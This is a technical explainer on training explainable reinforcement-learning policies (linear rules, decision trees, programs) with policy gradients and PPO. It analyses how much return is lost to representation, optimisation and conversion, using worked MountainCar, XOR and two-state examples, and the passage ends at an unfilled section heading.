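# Training explainable policies with policy gradients, and what it costs in performance

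## Policies, policy gradients and explainable functions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent's policy is the rule that picks its actions. In most recent work the policy is a neural network, which computes each action using thousands or millions of numerical weights learned in training. Nobody can tell why the agent chose an action by looking at these weights. An explainable policy is one whose whole computation a person can read and follow, such as a short list of if-then tests. (Many papers write "interpretable" for the same thing.) *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) gives medicine as its example of a field that needs such policies. Policy gradients, a family of methods mostly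 used to train neural networks, can also train some explainable policies. The open question is how much reward the agent gives up if its policy has to stay readable.

### The decision problem

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) defines an MDP as having four parts: a set $S$ of states, a set $A$ of actions, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a transition function $p(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Each state is a list of values called features.

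The running example is MountainCar, a standard practice task. A simulated car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to rock back and forth to gain speed. The state has two features, position $x$ and velocity $v$. The three actions are push left, do nothing and push right. The score drops by one point at every time step until the car reaches the flag on the right-hand hill.

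A policy $\pi$ maps a state to an action, or to a probability for each action, $\pi(a \mid s)$. The return is the total reward of an episode, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$, a MountainCar return of −110 means the car needed 110 steps. The agent's goal is a policy with the highest expected return, $J(\pi)$.

Learning is model-free if the agent never receives $R$ or $p$ and never tries to estimate them. It adjusts the policy using only the states, actions and rewards it records as it acts.

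### The policy-gradient formula

Suppose the policy contains adjustable numbers $\theta$, its parameters. A policy-gradient method estimates in which direction to nudge $\theta$ so that the expected return goes up, takes a small step that way, and repeats. In the form that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) give in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, the direction is

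$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; A(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over episodes that the agent plays with its current policy. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes action $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$. The advantage $A(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected return after taking $a_t$ in $s_t$, minus $V(s_t)$, the expected return from $s_t$ under the current policy. Following the gradient raises the probability of an action that is better than the policy's average (positive advantage) and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

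The transition function does not appear in the gradient, which is why the method is model-free. *Policy Gradient Methods*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes, derives this by writing the probability of an entire episode as a product of the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each next state. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only the policy's terms contain $\theta$, so the derivatives of all the others are zero. Subtracting $V(s_t)$ reduces the noise in the gradient estimate without changing its average. The average stays the same because the action probabilities in a state always add up to one, so any changes to them cancel, and a quantity that depends only on the state drops out. Without the subtraction, a batch of episodes with uniformly high returns would push up the probability of every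 action in it, good or bad.

The same notes work through an example small enough to do by hand. In some state there are two actions and one parameter, $\theta = 1$. The bad action has the feature value 3 and leads to a return of 1; the good action has the feature value 1 and leads to a return of 100. The policy is a softmax, a formula that turns scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\theta f(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\theta f(s,b)}}.$$

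This gives the bad action a probability of 0.88 and the good one 0.12. For a softmax, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$ is the action's feature minus the average feature, here 3 − 2.76 = 0.24 for the bad action and 1 − 2.76 = −1.76 for the good one. The average return is about 12.8, so the advantages are −11.8 and 87.2. Multiplying each action's advantage by its $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$ and taking the probability-weighted sum gives a gradient of about −20.8. Gradient ascent therefore lowers $\theta$, which makes the good action more likely.

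### Why the probabilities must change smoothly

The formula contains a derivative of $\log \pi_\theta$, so that derivative has to exist and carry information. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues assume that the policy is differentiable, so a small change in $\theta$ makes only a small change in the agent's behaviour. A policy that always takes its preferred action breaks this assumption, because a tiny change in $\theta$ can change which action it prefers. A softmax policy avoids this problem. Parr (2024), in *Policy Search*, points out that gradient ascent cannot tune a "take the maximum" step, whereas a softmax has gradients and can still come as close to a fixed choice as training pushes it.

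Choosing actions at random is not enough to make every part of an if-then rule trainable by policy gradients. Suppose a rule pushes right with probability 0.9 if $v > \tau$ and with probability 0.1 otherwise, and the agent has recorded a step with $v = 0.02$ while $\tau$ was 0.010. Moving $\tau$ to 0.011 leaves the probability for that step at 0.9, so the derivative with respect to $\tau$ is zero. It stays zero until $\tau$ reaches 0.02, where the probability drops to 0.1. On almost every recorded step, the formula therefore gives no signal about $\tau$, even though a different threshold would change what the car does in some states and so change the return. The probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 do get a usable gradient, so policy gradients can tune what a rule does when its condition holds, but they need an additional technique to tune the condition itself.

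A second limitation also applies to neural networks. Sutton and colleagues proved that their version of the method converges, but only to a local optimum, which is a policy that no small change improves. The same class may contain a much better policy.

### PPO's clipped objective

The gradient gives the direction in which to change the policy's parameters but little information about how far to move them. In the two-action example, a step size of 0.1 moves $\theta$ from 1 to −1.08, which raises the good action's probability from 0.12 to 0.90. Such a large change is harmless here because the advantages are exact. In practice, they are noisy estimates from a limited batch of episodes, and a change that large based on a bad estimate can ruin a policy.

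Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used remedy, from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It compares the new policy $\pi_\theta$ with $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the one that collected the data, through the ratio

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big/\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t),$$

and maximises

$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big],$$

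where $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage and "clip" cuts the ratio off at the two limits. A typical $\epsilon$ is 0.2, so the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. Say an action has an advantage of 2 and its ratio has already risen to 1.5. The unclipped term is 3, the clipped term is 2.4, and the minimum is 2.4. Raising the probability further gains nothing, so the push stops. Now let the advantage be −2 with the same ratio. The terms are −3 and −2.4, the minimum is −3, and the gradient still works to bring the probability back down. The objective ignores a change in the ratio only where the change would make the objective look better.

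This limit lets the agent take many gradient steps on one batch of data instead of just one. A comparison on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each, scaled scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, while the same procedure without any limit averaged −0.39.

Those policies were neural networks, but the objective uses only the action probabilities, so any policy class that gives smooth probabilities can replace the network.

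### Actor and critic

The advantage is not in the recorded data, so the agent has to estimate it. The usual way is to train a second function, the critic, which predicts the expected return $V(s)$ from a state. The policy is then the actor. A one-step estimate of the advantage is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Suppose the critic predicts 100 more steps to the flag in MountainCar, so $V(s_t) = -100$. The car pushes left, receives a reward of −1, and reaches a state whose predicted value is −95. With $\gamma = 1$, $\delta_t = -1 - 95 + 100 = 4$, so the push worked out four steps better than expected.

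An inaccurate critic can mislead the actor. In the estimator of Schulman and colleagues (2015), a setting $\lambda$ controls how much the estimates rely on the critic. At $\lambda = 1$, the estimator uses the rewards that followed and subtracts the critic's prediction only as a baseline, so errors in the critic introduce no bias, but the estimates are noisy. Lower values reduce the noise but allow the critic's errors to bias the estimates. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise because it can leave training stuck at a poor policy no matter how much data there is, whereas noise averages out with more data.

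This is a good reason to give the critic all the capacity it needs, and an explainable policy does not prevent that, because the critic is used only in training. After training, the actor alone computes the actions. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) uses this arrangement, with a decision tree as the actor and a full neural network as the critic. Actor and critic sometimes share layers when both are networks, but a tree actor must not, because a tree that takes its inputs from a network's hidden layers is no longer readable.

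The split also suits some tasks because a good policy is easier to write down than a good formula for the expected return. Parr's example is the inverted pendulum, a pole that the agent has to keep upright. A good formula for the expected return is hard to find, but a nearly optimal policy is to push the other way when the angle and the angular velocity have the same sign, and otherwise do nothing.

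### Classes of explainable policy

A policy class is the set of functions that training searches over, such as all trees with at most 16 leaves. Six classes come up often. The examples below are made up, except for Parr's pendulum rule. In them, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

| Class | Small example | What a policy gradient can adjust |
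|---|---|---|
| Linear rule | Score each action by a weighted sum of $x$ and $v$; take the highest score | All the weights, if a softmax turns the scores into probabilities |
| Hard tree | If $v > 0$ push right, otherwise push left | The action probabilities at the leaves, but not the thresholds or the choice of feature |
| Oblique tree | If $2x + 100v + 1 > 0$ push right, otherwise push left | The same as for a hard tree |
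| Soft tree | Go to the "push right" leaf with weight $\sigma(2x + 100v + 1)$ and to the "push left" leaf with the remaining weight | Everything |
| Program | If angle and angular velocity have the same sign, push the other way; otherwise do nothing | Constants outside the tests, but not the structure |
| Formula | Force $= v / (\lvert v\rvert + 0.01)$, for a version of the task with a continuous force | The constants, but not which operations appear |

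The oblique tree and the soft tree in the table contain the same weighted sum, which is 2 at $x = -0.5$ and $v = 0.02$. The oblique tree takes one branch and pushes right. The soft tree sends the state down both branches, with weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Using both branches gives the soft tree its gradients, but it also makes the tree harder to read. A tree with one node is still easy to follow. In a soft tree of depth 5, all 32 leaves contribute to every action and each of the 31 nodes mixes all the features, and most people would not call the result readable.

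Linear rules escape this conflict, and Kohler and colleagues print a complete one for MountainCar:

$$y_0 = 0.969\,x - 30.830\,v + 0.575$$
$$y_1 = -0.205\,x + 22.592\,v - 0.63$$
$$y_2 = -0.763\,x + 8.237\,v + 0.054$$

The three scores belong to push left, do nothing and push right, and the car takes the action with the highest score. Let the car be near the bottom of the valley and rolling left, with $x = -0.5$ and $v = -0.02$. Then

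- $y_0 = -0.485 + 0.617 + 0.575 = 0.707$
- $y_1 = 0.103 - 0.452 - 0.63 = -0.979$
- $y_2 = 0.382 - 0.165 + 0.054 = 0.271$

and the car pushes left. With the velocity reversed to 0.02, the scores become −0.526, −0.076 and 0.600, and it pushes right. So it pushes the way it is already moving, which is how one gets a swing going.

Seeing that from the three lines alone takes some algebra, because a single score means little without the other two. Subtracting $y_2$ from $y_0$ shows that the policy prefers left to right when $1.732x - 39.067v + 0.521$ is positive. At $x = -0.5$, it prefers left when the car is rolling left faster than about 0.009. A person can check this rule but wouldn't understand it at a glance.

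### Readable as built, or explained afterwards

*TREX* (2026) makes the usual distinction between intrinsic and post-hoc explainability. Intrinsic explainability restricts the agent to structures that people can understand, such as trees and programs. Post-hoc explainability keeps a complex model and applies a separate method to interpret its behaviour. For example, if a network drives the car and a chart shows that velocity mattered most, the chart is a post-hoc explanation. It may be useful, but it may also be wrong about the network, whereas the three lines above are the policy itself and so cannot misdescribe it.

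A decision tree fitted to imitate a network is a post-hoc explanation if the network still computes the actions and the tree only describes how it does so. If the tree itself computes the actions, it is an explainable policy, regardless of how it was produced.

However, a tree policy is not necessarily readable. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, asks for simulatability: a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. He was writing about prediction models, not reinforcement learning, but the idea carries over easily. He noted that simulatability can refer to the total size of the model or to the amount of computation behind a single output. These are the same for the MountainCar rule, because every action uses all nine numbers, but they differ for a tree. A full tree of depth 10 has 1,023 tests,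 too many to hold in mind, yet any one action takes only ten comparisons. A person could therefore easily check what the tree does in a given state without knowing what it does overall.

Lipton concluded that linear models, rule lists and trees are not interpretable in themselves, and that a large enough one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies this criterion by limiting the depth of trees and searching for short formulas, and Kohler and colleagues measure its two senses automatically, using running time and file size. For scale, a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, the size used in the PPO robot experiments, would have 4,547 parameters for MountainCar.

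Lipton also described decomposability, which requires every part of a model, including its inputs, to have an intuitive meaning of its own. In a policy, a person can understand the condition "if $v > 0$" when $v$ is a velocity, but not "if pixel 4,071 is brighter than 0.3", although the two have the same form. Researchers therefore mostly test explainable policies on small simulated tasks with named features. For Atari video games, Kohler and colleagues replaced the screen image with a list of objects and their properties. Researchers who work this way assume that someone has already solved the problem of turning raw images into meaningful features.

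### Two routes and three losses

An explainable policy can be trained directly, by optimising the readable policy itself for return, or distilled, by training a neural policy and then fitting a readable one to imitate it. The second step of distillation is an ordinary prediction problem. Kohler and colleagues distilled the MountainCar rule above from the actions of a trained network. Saulières, whose survey covers papers up to 2024, counted 54 works that learn an understandable policy directly and 34 that fit a surrogate to an opaque one. The count of 54 slightly overstates the work on explainability, since 20 of those works concern hierarchical policies, which split a task into subtasks, and 8 of the 20 were not aimed at explainability. Only ten of the 54 learn decision trees, four learn equations and three learn programs.

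Either route can lose return, at three points. Write $J^*$ for the return of the best policy of any kind, $\Pi$ for the class in which training takes place, $\pi_T$ for the policy that training ends with, and $\hat{\pi}$ for the readable policy that finally acts. Then

$$J^* - J(\hat{\pi}) = \underbrace{J^* - \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi)}_{\text{representation loss}} + \underbrace{\max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi) - J(\pi_T)}_{\text{optimisation loss}} + \underbrace{J(\pi_T) - J(\hat{\pi})}_{\text{conversion loss}}.$$

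A toy problem from Sutton and Barto's textbook, which Parr reproduces, illustrates all three losses. An agent walks along a corridor of three squares towards a goal at the right-hand end and loses one point per step. In the middle square the controls are swapped, so "right" moves the agent left. An agent that can observe its position needs three steps, for a return of −3. If the policy is instead a single probability of choosing "right", the same in every square, the best value is about 0.59, with a return of about −11.6. The difference of 8.6 is representation loss, which training cannot recover. If training stops at a probability of 0.95, the return is about −44, and the further 32 points are optimisation loss. If training does find 0.59 but the policy is then simplified to its more likely action, "always go right", the agent moves back and forth between the first two squares for ever.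 The conversion loss therefore has no limit, even though the simpler rule looks like a reasonable summary of the trained policy.

If the actor is a tree throughout training, the third term is zero because nothing is converted. The term appears when researchers train a soft tree and harden it afterwards, or when they distill a trained network into a tree. Marton and colleagues call it information loss. In distillation, the term combines two possible causes. The tree may imitate the network badly, or no tree of that size may be able to match the network.

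Measuring the terms separately requires $J^*$ and the best return within the class, which are known only for small problems. Most experiments instead measure the gap to a trained neural policy. That policy also has an optimisation loss, so the gap can understate the return lost by requiring a readable policy, and can even be negative.

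## What theory says about limiting the policy class

If a policy keeps its readable form throughout training, the conversion loss is zero, and the gap to the best possible return is the representation loss plus the optimisation loss. Shrinking the class $\Pi$ cannot reduce the representation loss, but it could raise or lower the optimisation loss. A smaller class leaves less to search, but it may lack the intermediate policies that training could pass through to get from a bad policy to a good one.

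### Both losses in a four-state task

Consider a task that lasts one step. The state has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and the four combinations are equally likely. The agent chooses action 0 or 1. It receives a reward of 1 if its action equals the XOR of the features (1 when exactly one feature is 1, otherwise 0), and 0 if not. The best possible return is 1.

A linear rule chooses action 1 when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$. The rule $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5 > 0$ is right in three of the four states and wrong at (1, 1). No linear rule does better, because no straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). A tree of depth 1 is right in only half the states, because it tests one feature and the right action depends on both. A tree of depth 2 can test both features and be right in all four states.

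| Policy class | Best return | Representation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rule | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Tree of depth 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tree of depth 2 | 1 | 0 |

Now train the linear rule with a policy gradient. A softmax over the two actions gives action 1 the probability $\sigma(z)$, with $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$. Writing $y$ for the correct action in each state, the gradient with respect to $(w_1, w_2, b)$ is

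$$\nabla J = \tfrac14 \sum_{x} (2y-1)\,\sigma'(z)\,(x_1, x_2, 1).$$

If all the weights start at zero, $\sigma'(z)$ is 1/4 in every state and factors out. The rest of the gradient is $(0,1,1) + (1,0,1)$ from the two states where action 1 is correct, minus $(0,0,1) + (1,1,1)$ from the other two, which is zero. Exact gradient ascent therefore never changes the weights, and the policy keeps choosing at random. It earns 0.5, so it has an optimisation loss of 0.25 on top of the representation loss of 0.25.

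This starting point is not a peak. Setting $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ raises the return to about 0.52. Gradients estimated from sampled episodes are rarely exactly zero, so in practice noise would move the weights. The losses also depend on the features. With the product $x_1x_2$ as a third feature, the linear rule $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2 - 0.5 > 0$ earns a return of 1, and the gradient at zero weights is no longer zero.

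### A trap in a class that contains the best policy

Optimisation loss can also occur alone. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) describes a task with two states, left and right, and two actions, "go left" and "go right". The penalty per step is 1 for staying on the left, 2 for switching sides and 0 for staying on the right. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, which is the probability of going right from either state. If the discount factor is above 1/2, $\theta = 1$ is the best policy of any kind, so the representation loss is zero.

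DeWeese and Qu (2026), in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, study this task with $\gamma = 0.8$ and 60% of episodes starting on the left. With those numbers the return works out to

$$J(\theta) = -5.4 - 7.8\,\theta + 12\,\theta^2.$$

Always going left gives a return of −5.4, and always going right gives −1.2. The return is lowest at $\theta = 0.325$. If gradient ascent starts anywhere below that value, it moves $\theta$ to 0 and ends with an optimisation loss of 4.2. If it starts at $\theta = 0.5$, it reaches the optimum.

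To see why, suppose the policy almost always goes left, and consider changing a single action. In the left state, choosing "right" once gives a reward of −2, and going straight back gives another −2, so the return falls from −5 to −6.8. In the right state, choosing "right" once raises the return from −6 to −4.8. But the agent spends nearly all its time in the left state, with an expected discounted number of visits of 4.6, compared with 0.4 for the right state. The gradient is $4.6 \times (-1.8) + 0.4 \times 1.2 = -7.8$, so $\theta$ falls.

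DeWeese and Qu call the policy gradient myopic because it evaluates one changed action followed by the old policy. Moving right increases the return only if the agent then stays there, but near $\theta = 0$ the probability of choosing "right" twice is of order $\theta^2$, so its derivative at $\theta = 0$ is zero.

### When following the gradient is enough

Bhandari and Russo identified a property that rules out such traps, closure under policy improvement. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The improved policy takes the best action in each state by that measure:

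$$\pi^+(s) = \arg\max_a Q^\pi(s,a).$$

A class is closed if it contains an improved policy $\pi^+$ for every $\pi$ in the class. The two-state class is not closed, because the improved version of a policy that almost always goes left would go left in the left state and right in the right state, and no single $\theta$ does both.

Bhandari and Russo proved that, for closed classes, a policy is optimal if following the gradient cannot improve it further. The result also requires that the return be differentiable in the parameters, that the one-step problem of finding $\pi^+$ within the class have no false optima, and that episodes start in a wide enough range of states to cover those an optimal policy visits. The proof uses the fact that the policy gradient at $\pi$ equals the gradient of this one-step problem. If $\pi$ is not optimal, $\pi^+$ is better and lies within the class, so the one-step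 problem can still be improved and its gradient cannot be zero.

Closure also implies that the class contains an optimal policy. So the theorem covers only classes with no representation loss, and it shows that exact gradients need not add an optimisation loss. A few readable classes qualify for particular problems:

- Linear rules, when the next state is a linear function of the state and action and the costs are quadratic. The return from following a linear rule is then a quadratic function of the state, which makes the best next action linear in the state too.
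- Threshold rules for optimal stopping, where the agent decides when to accept an offer or quit. A threshold gets no signal from individual recorded steps, but the theorem assumes exact gradients of the expected return, which can change smoothly with the threshold when states vary continuously.
- Base-stock rules for managing inventory over a fixed number of periods ("order enough to bring the stock up to this level"). Here a weaker condition suffices. The class only has to contain an optimal policy, provided that each period has its own parameters.

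The last exception helps little with trees. A manager can read twelve monthly stock levels, but people are unlikely to read a separate decision tree for each of the 110 steps in a MountainCar episode.

### Bounds for classes that fall short

If a class is only nearly closed, Bhandari and Russo can still limit the damage. Let $\varepsilon$ be the advantage that the best one-step improvement of any kind has over the best one within the class, averaged over the states the current policy visits. For total discounted return, their bound on any policy where the gradient gets stuck is

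$$J^* - J(\pi) \le \frac{C\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The factor $C$ is at most the largest ratio, over all states, between how often an optimal policy visits a state and how often episodes start there. At the stuck policy in the two-state task, the forbidden improvement is worth 1.2 in the right state, where the agent spends 8% of its discounted time, so $\varepsilon = 0.096$. An optimal policy spends 88% of its time in that state and 40% of episodes start there, so $C$ is at most 2.2. The bound is 5.28, not far above the actual loss of 4.2, so a mismatch between the class and the task that seems negligible can greatly reduce return.

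Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, take a different approach and compare the trained policy with any other policy $\tilde\pi$, which may be the best one in the class. Their result concerns the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each step according to how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities. For the best policy $\pi_{\text{best}}$ found in $T$ updates, the expected gap satisfies

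$$J(\tilde\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{best}}) \le \frac{W}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2\beta\log|A|}{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}}{(1-\gamma)^3}} + \frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term shrinks with more updates. In it, $W$ limits the size of an update, $|A|$ is the number of actions, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the gradient of the log-probabilities can change. The second term contains the estimation error $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$, which shrinks with more data, and a factor $\kappa$ that reflects how well that data covers what $\tilde\pi$ does.

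The third term remains however long training runs, and it can be nonzero even when $\tilde\pi$ is in the policy class. At each update, the method approximates the advantages by a weighted sum of the derivatives $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. The error $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ is the mean squared error of that approximation in the situations that $\tilde\pi$ encounters. In the XOR task at zero weights, the advantage is 0.5 for the correct action and −0.5 for the wrong one, and a linear policy's best fit is zero everywhere. That gives $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}} = 0.25$ and, with $\gamma = 0$ for a one-step task, a third term of 0.5. Training gets stuck 0.25 below the best linear rule, which is well within the bound.

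For linear softmax policies, Agarwal and colleagues also bound $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ by the error on the data seen in training, multiplied by a distribution-mismatch factor. This factor is roughly the largest ratio, over all states, of how often $\tilde\pi$ visits a state to how often the policy in training does. For the right-hand state in the two-state task, the ratio is 88% to 8%, or 11. Errors in that state therefore have little effect on the training error, even though they matter a great deal for the policy one would like to reach. Agarwal and colleagues showed that methods using only the plain gradient cannot avoid a dependence of this kind, even with exact gradients and a class that contains every policy.

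### Why small readable classes usually break the conditions

A hard tree with fixed tests sorts the states into groups, one per leaf, and uses the same action probabilities for every state in a group. Theorists call this state aggregation. The policy in the two-state task is the extreme case, a tree with only one leaf.

For such a tree to be closed, the same next action must be best in every state of a leaf, and this must hold for every policy in the class, including the bad ones early in training. "Always go right" is optimal in both states of the two-state task, but the best next action differs between them while the policy mostly goes left. Adding a single test ("is the agent on the left?") gives each state its own probability, which makes the class complete and removes the trap. The representation loss was zero before and after, so the only benefit of the larger tree is that following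 the gradient now leads to the optimum. In general, adding leaves reduces these differences within each leaf but makes the tree longer to read.

The bound of Agarwal and colleagues also requires the log-probabilities to change smoothly with the parameters. Linear softmax policies with bounded features meet this requirement, but hard trees do not, because their probabilities jump when a threshold moves past a state.

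Starting states are a further obstacle. Every MountainCar episode begins with the car at rest near the bottom of the valley, but a good policy spends much of its time moving fast or high on a slope. No episode starts in those states, so $C$ can be infinite, in which case the bound guarantees nothing. Bhandari and Russo assume a simulator that can start episodes in any state, which is reasonable for MountainCar but not for treating hospital patients.

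More recent theory has not removed these conditions. *Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation* (2025) still assumes either closure or a gradient-dominance condition, under which a small gradient implies a nearly optimal policy. It gives the local optima of incomplete classes as the reason. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) includes an example in which a linear softmax policy, trained with exact gradients from the weights $(-\ln 2, \ln 2)$, never converges to the best action. The example is a one-step choice among several actions, so myopia cannot explain the failure.

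All of these conditions are sufficient, but training may well succeed without them, as it does in the two-state task starting from $\theta = 0.5$. Experiments are needed to find out how often it does so on realistic tasks.

### Testing a policy for several steps

DeWeese and Qu propose a gradient that escapes myopic traps. Their training policy is a probability distribution over deterministic policies, such as all decision trees of depth 2. The agent draws one tree, follows it for $k$ steps, then draws again. An ordinary random policy corresponds to $k = 1$. With a larger $k$, the agent follows each tree long enough to see some of its delayed benefits. The gradient adjusts the probabilities of whole trees, so it needs no derivative with respect to a split threshold.

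In the two-state task, the agent now commits to "right" or "left" for $k$ steps. At $\theta = 0$, the slope of the $k$-step return is −7.8 for $k = 1$ and about −1.1 for $k = 2$. For $k = 3$ it is about +1.0, so the trap disappears. In DeWeese and Qu's simulation, the escape also occurs at $k = 3$.

Their general theorem covers any set of deterministic policies, with no requirement of closure. Wherever the $k$-step gradient gets stuck, a policy drawn from the trained distribution has an expected return within

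$$\frac{8\,\gamma^k\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

of the best deterministic policy in the set, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward or cost in a single step. The bound shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows, but it starts out large. For the two-state task it equals $80 \times 0.8^k$, which excludes the bad policy only from $k = 14$. For MountainCar with $\gamma = 0.99$, guaranteeing a result within one point of the best would take $k$ of about 670, several times the length of a good episode. At that point the agent is simply running each candidate tree from start to finish and comparing scores.

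The other difficulty is the number of candidate policies. With ten possible thresholds for each of MountainCar's two features, there are 20 possible tests. A full tree of depth 2 has three tests and four leaves, each with three possible actions, so there are $20^3 \times 3^4 = 648{,}000$ trees. At depth 3 there are more than eight trillion. DeWeese and Qu suggest that a generative model could represent the distribution over policies, but they have tested the method only on small examples. They leave to future work the case where rewards and transitions are unknown, which is usual in reinforcement learning. Finding the best policy that reacts only to the current observation is NP-hard in general, so a method that is always both fast and exact is unlikely.

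Their benchmark is also the best deterministic policy in the class, which may perform poorly. In the corridor with swapped controls, where all squares look alike, neither deterministic policy reaches the goal, while the best stochastic policy reaches it in about 12 steps on average.

### Mazes, where a tree loses nothing

The theory so far mostly concerns optimisation loss. Representation loss depends on the task, and for one family of tasks a fairly shallow tree has no representation loss. In *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) consider a maze in $d$ dimensions with $k$ box-shaped obstacles. The agent moves one unit at a time along one axis and receives a reward of $-1$ for each move until it reaches the goal. They proved that some optimal policy is an oblique tree whose depth grows no faster than $\log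 k + 2^d$.

In two dimensions, the construction extends every obstacle edge into a line across the whole maze and adds two more lines through the goal. These lines divide the maze into rectangular cells, each either completely free or completely blocked. Within a free cell, the order of the agent's horizontal and vertical moves does not affect the length of its path. Mansour and colleagues use this to show that some shortest path always leaves a cell through a corner and then goes from corner to corner until it reaches the goal. There are finitely many corners, so a standard shortest-path algorithm can compute the remaining distance from each.

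The tree first finds the agent's cell by binary search, which takes about $\log k$ tests per axis. It then compares the cell's four corners by the agent's distance to each corner plus the remaining distance from there. Suppose a cell runs from (0, 0) to (4, 3), with 7 steps left from its lower-left corner and 2 from its upper-right corner. For an agent at $(x, y)$, the lower-left corner is at least as good if $x + y + 7 \le (4 - x) + (3 - y) + 2$, which simplifies to $x + y \le 1$. Every comparison is a linear test of this kind. A cell in $d$ dimensions has $2^d$ corners, which accounts for the second term in the depth.

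A shallow tree can still be large. Ten obstacles in the plane can produce 21 lines per axis and so 484 cells. The agent needs at most about 13 tests to choose an action, which a person could check by hand, but the complete tree has hundreds of leaves. By Lipton's distinction, each decision is easy to simulate but the policy as a whole is not. The $2^d$ term also makes the tree deep when there are many features. With $d = 10$, comparing the corners alone can take 1,023 tests. Mansour and colleagues mention drug dosing as a problem one could treat as a maze, but with many drugs their tree would be far too deep to follow.

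The construction is also a planning algorithm that requires a complete map and involves no trial and error, so the theorem gives no reason to think that a policy gradient would find the tree. The result still holds under one kind of noise, where each move has a fixed probability of failing and leaving the agent in place. Mansour and colleagues leave other kinds of noise and tasks other than mazes as open problems, and say it is unknown how much performance is lost by requiring an interpretable policy in Go, chess and Atari games.

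### The argument from many good models

The maze proof works because a maze has many shortest paths and one of them is simple. Cynthia Rudin, who co-wrote the proof, and other colleagues have argued that something similar holds for prediction models in general. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the "Rashomon effect". *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) connects the size of this set of good models to whether it contains a simple one. If the set is large and simple functions are spread densely enough among the complex ones, the set should include a simple function.

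According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), noise makes the set of good models large, because the data cannot distinguish between many of the candidate models when outcomes are partly random. The paper also proves that the share of good models is larger among shallow trees than among deep ones. Its measurements on 19 datasets, with both trees and linear models, show that this share falls as the class becomes more complex. Rudin and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, describe the link between many good models and simple accurate ones more cautiously, as a correlation. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) states that for the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity to disappear, there must be enough noise and the simple class must approximate the complex one well.

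The argument depends mostly on the second condition, which comes close to assuming that the representation loss is small. Without that condition, noise can shrink the loss without eliminating it, as in the XOR task. If the reward is reversed at random 10% of the time, the best possible return falls from 1 to 0.9 and the best linear rule's return falls from 0.75 to 0.70, so the representation loss shrinks from 0.25 to 0.20. It reaches zero only when the reward is pure chance.

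These results are about predictions on a fixed dataset, so they don't carry over directly to reinforcement learning. A prediction model's error on one case doesn't affect the others, but a policy's actions determine which states come next. In the corridor, "always go right" agrees with the optimal policy in two squares out of three but never reaches the goal. Many simulated tasks also have little or no noise in their transitions. They may still have many near-optimal policies, because the choice of action barely matters in plenty of states, but this depends on the task and no general theorem guarantees it.

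The share of good policies in a class matters for training, but a high share does not guarantee that the gradient will find one. Of the 128 ways to fill in a depth-2 tree for the XOR task, two are perfect, so finding one by drawing trees at random takes about 64 attempts on average. Plain gradient ascent on a linear rule, started at zero, would not reach 0.75.

### Universal approximation needs deep trees

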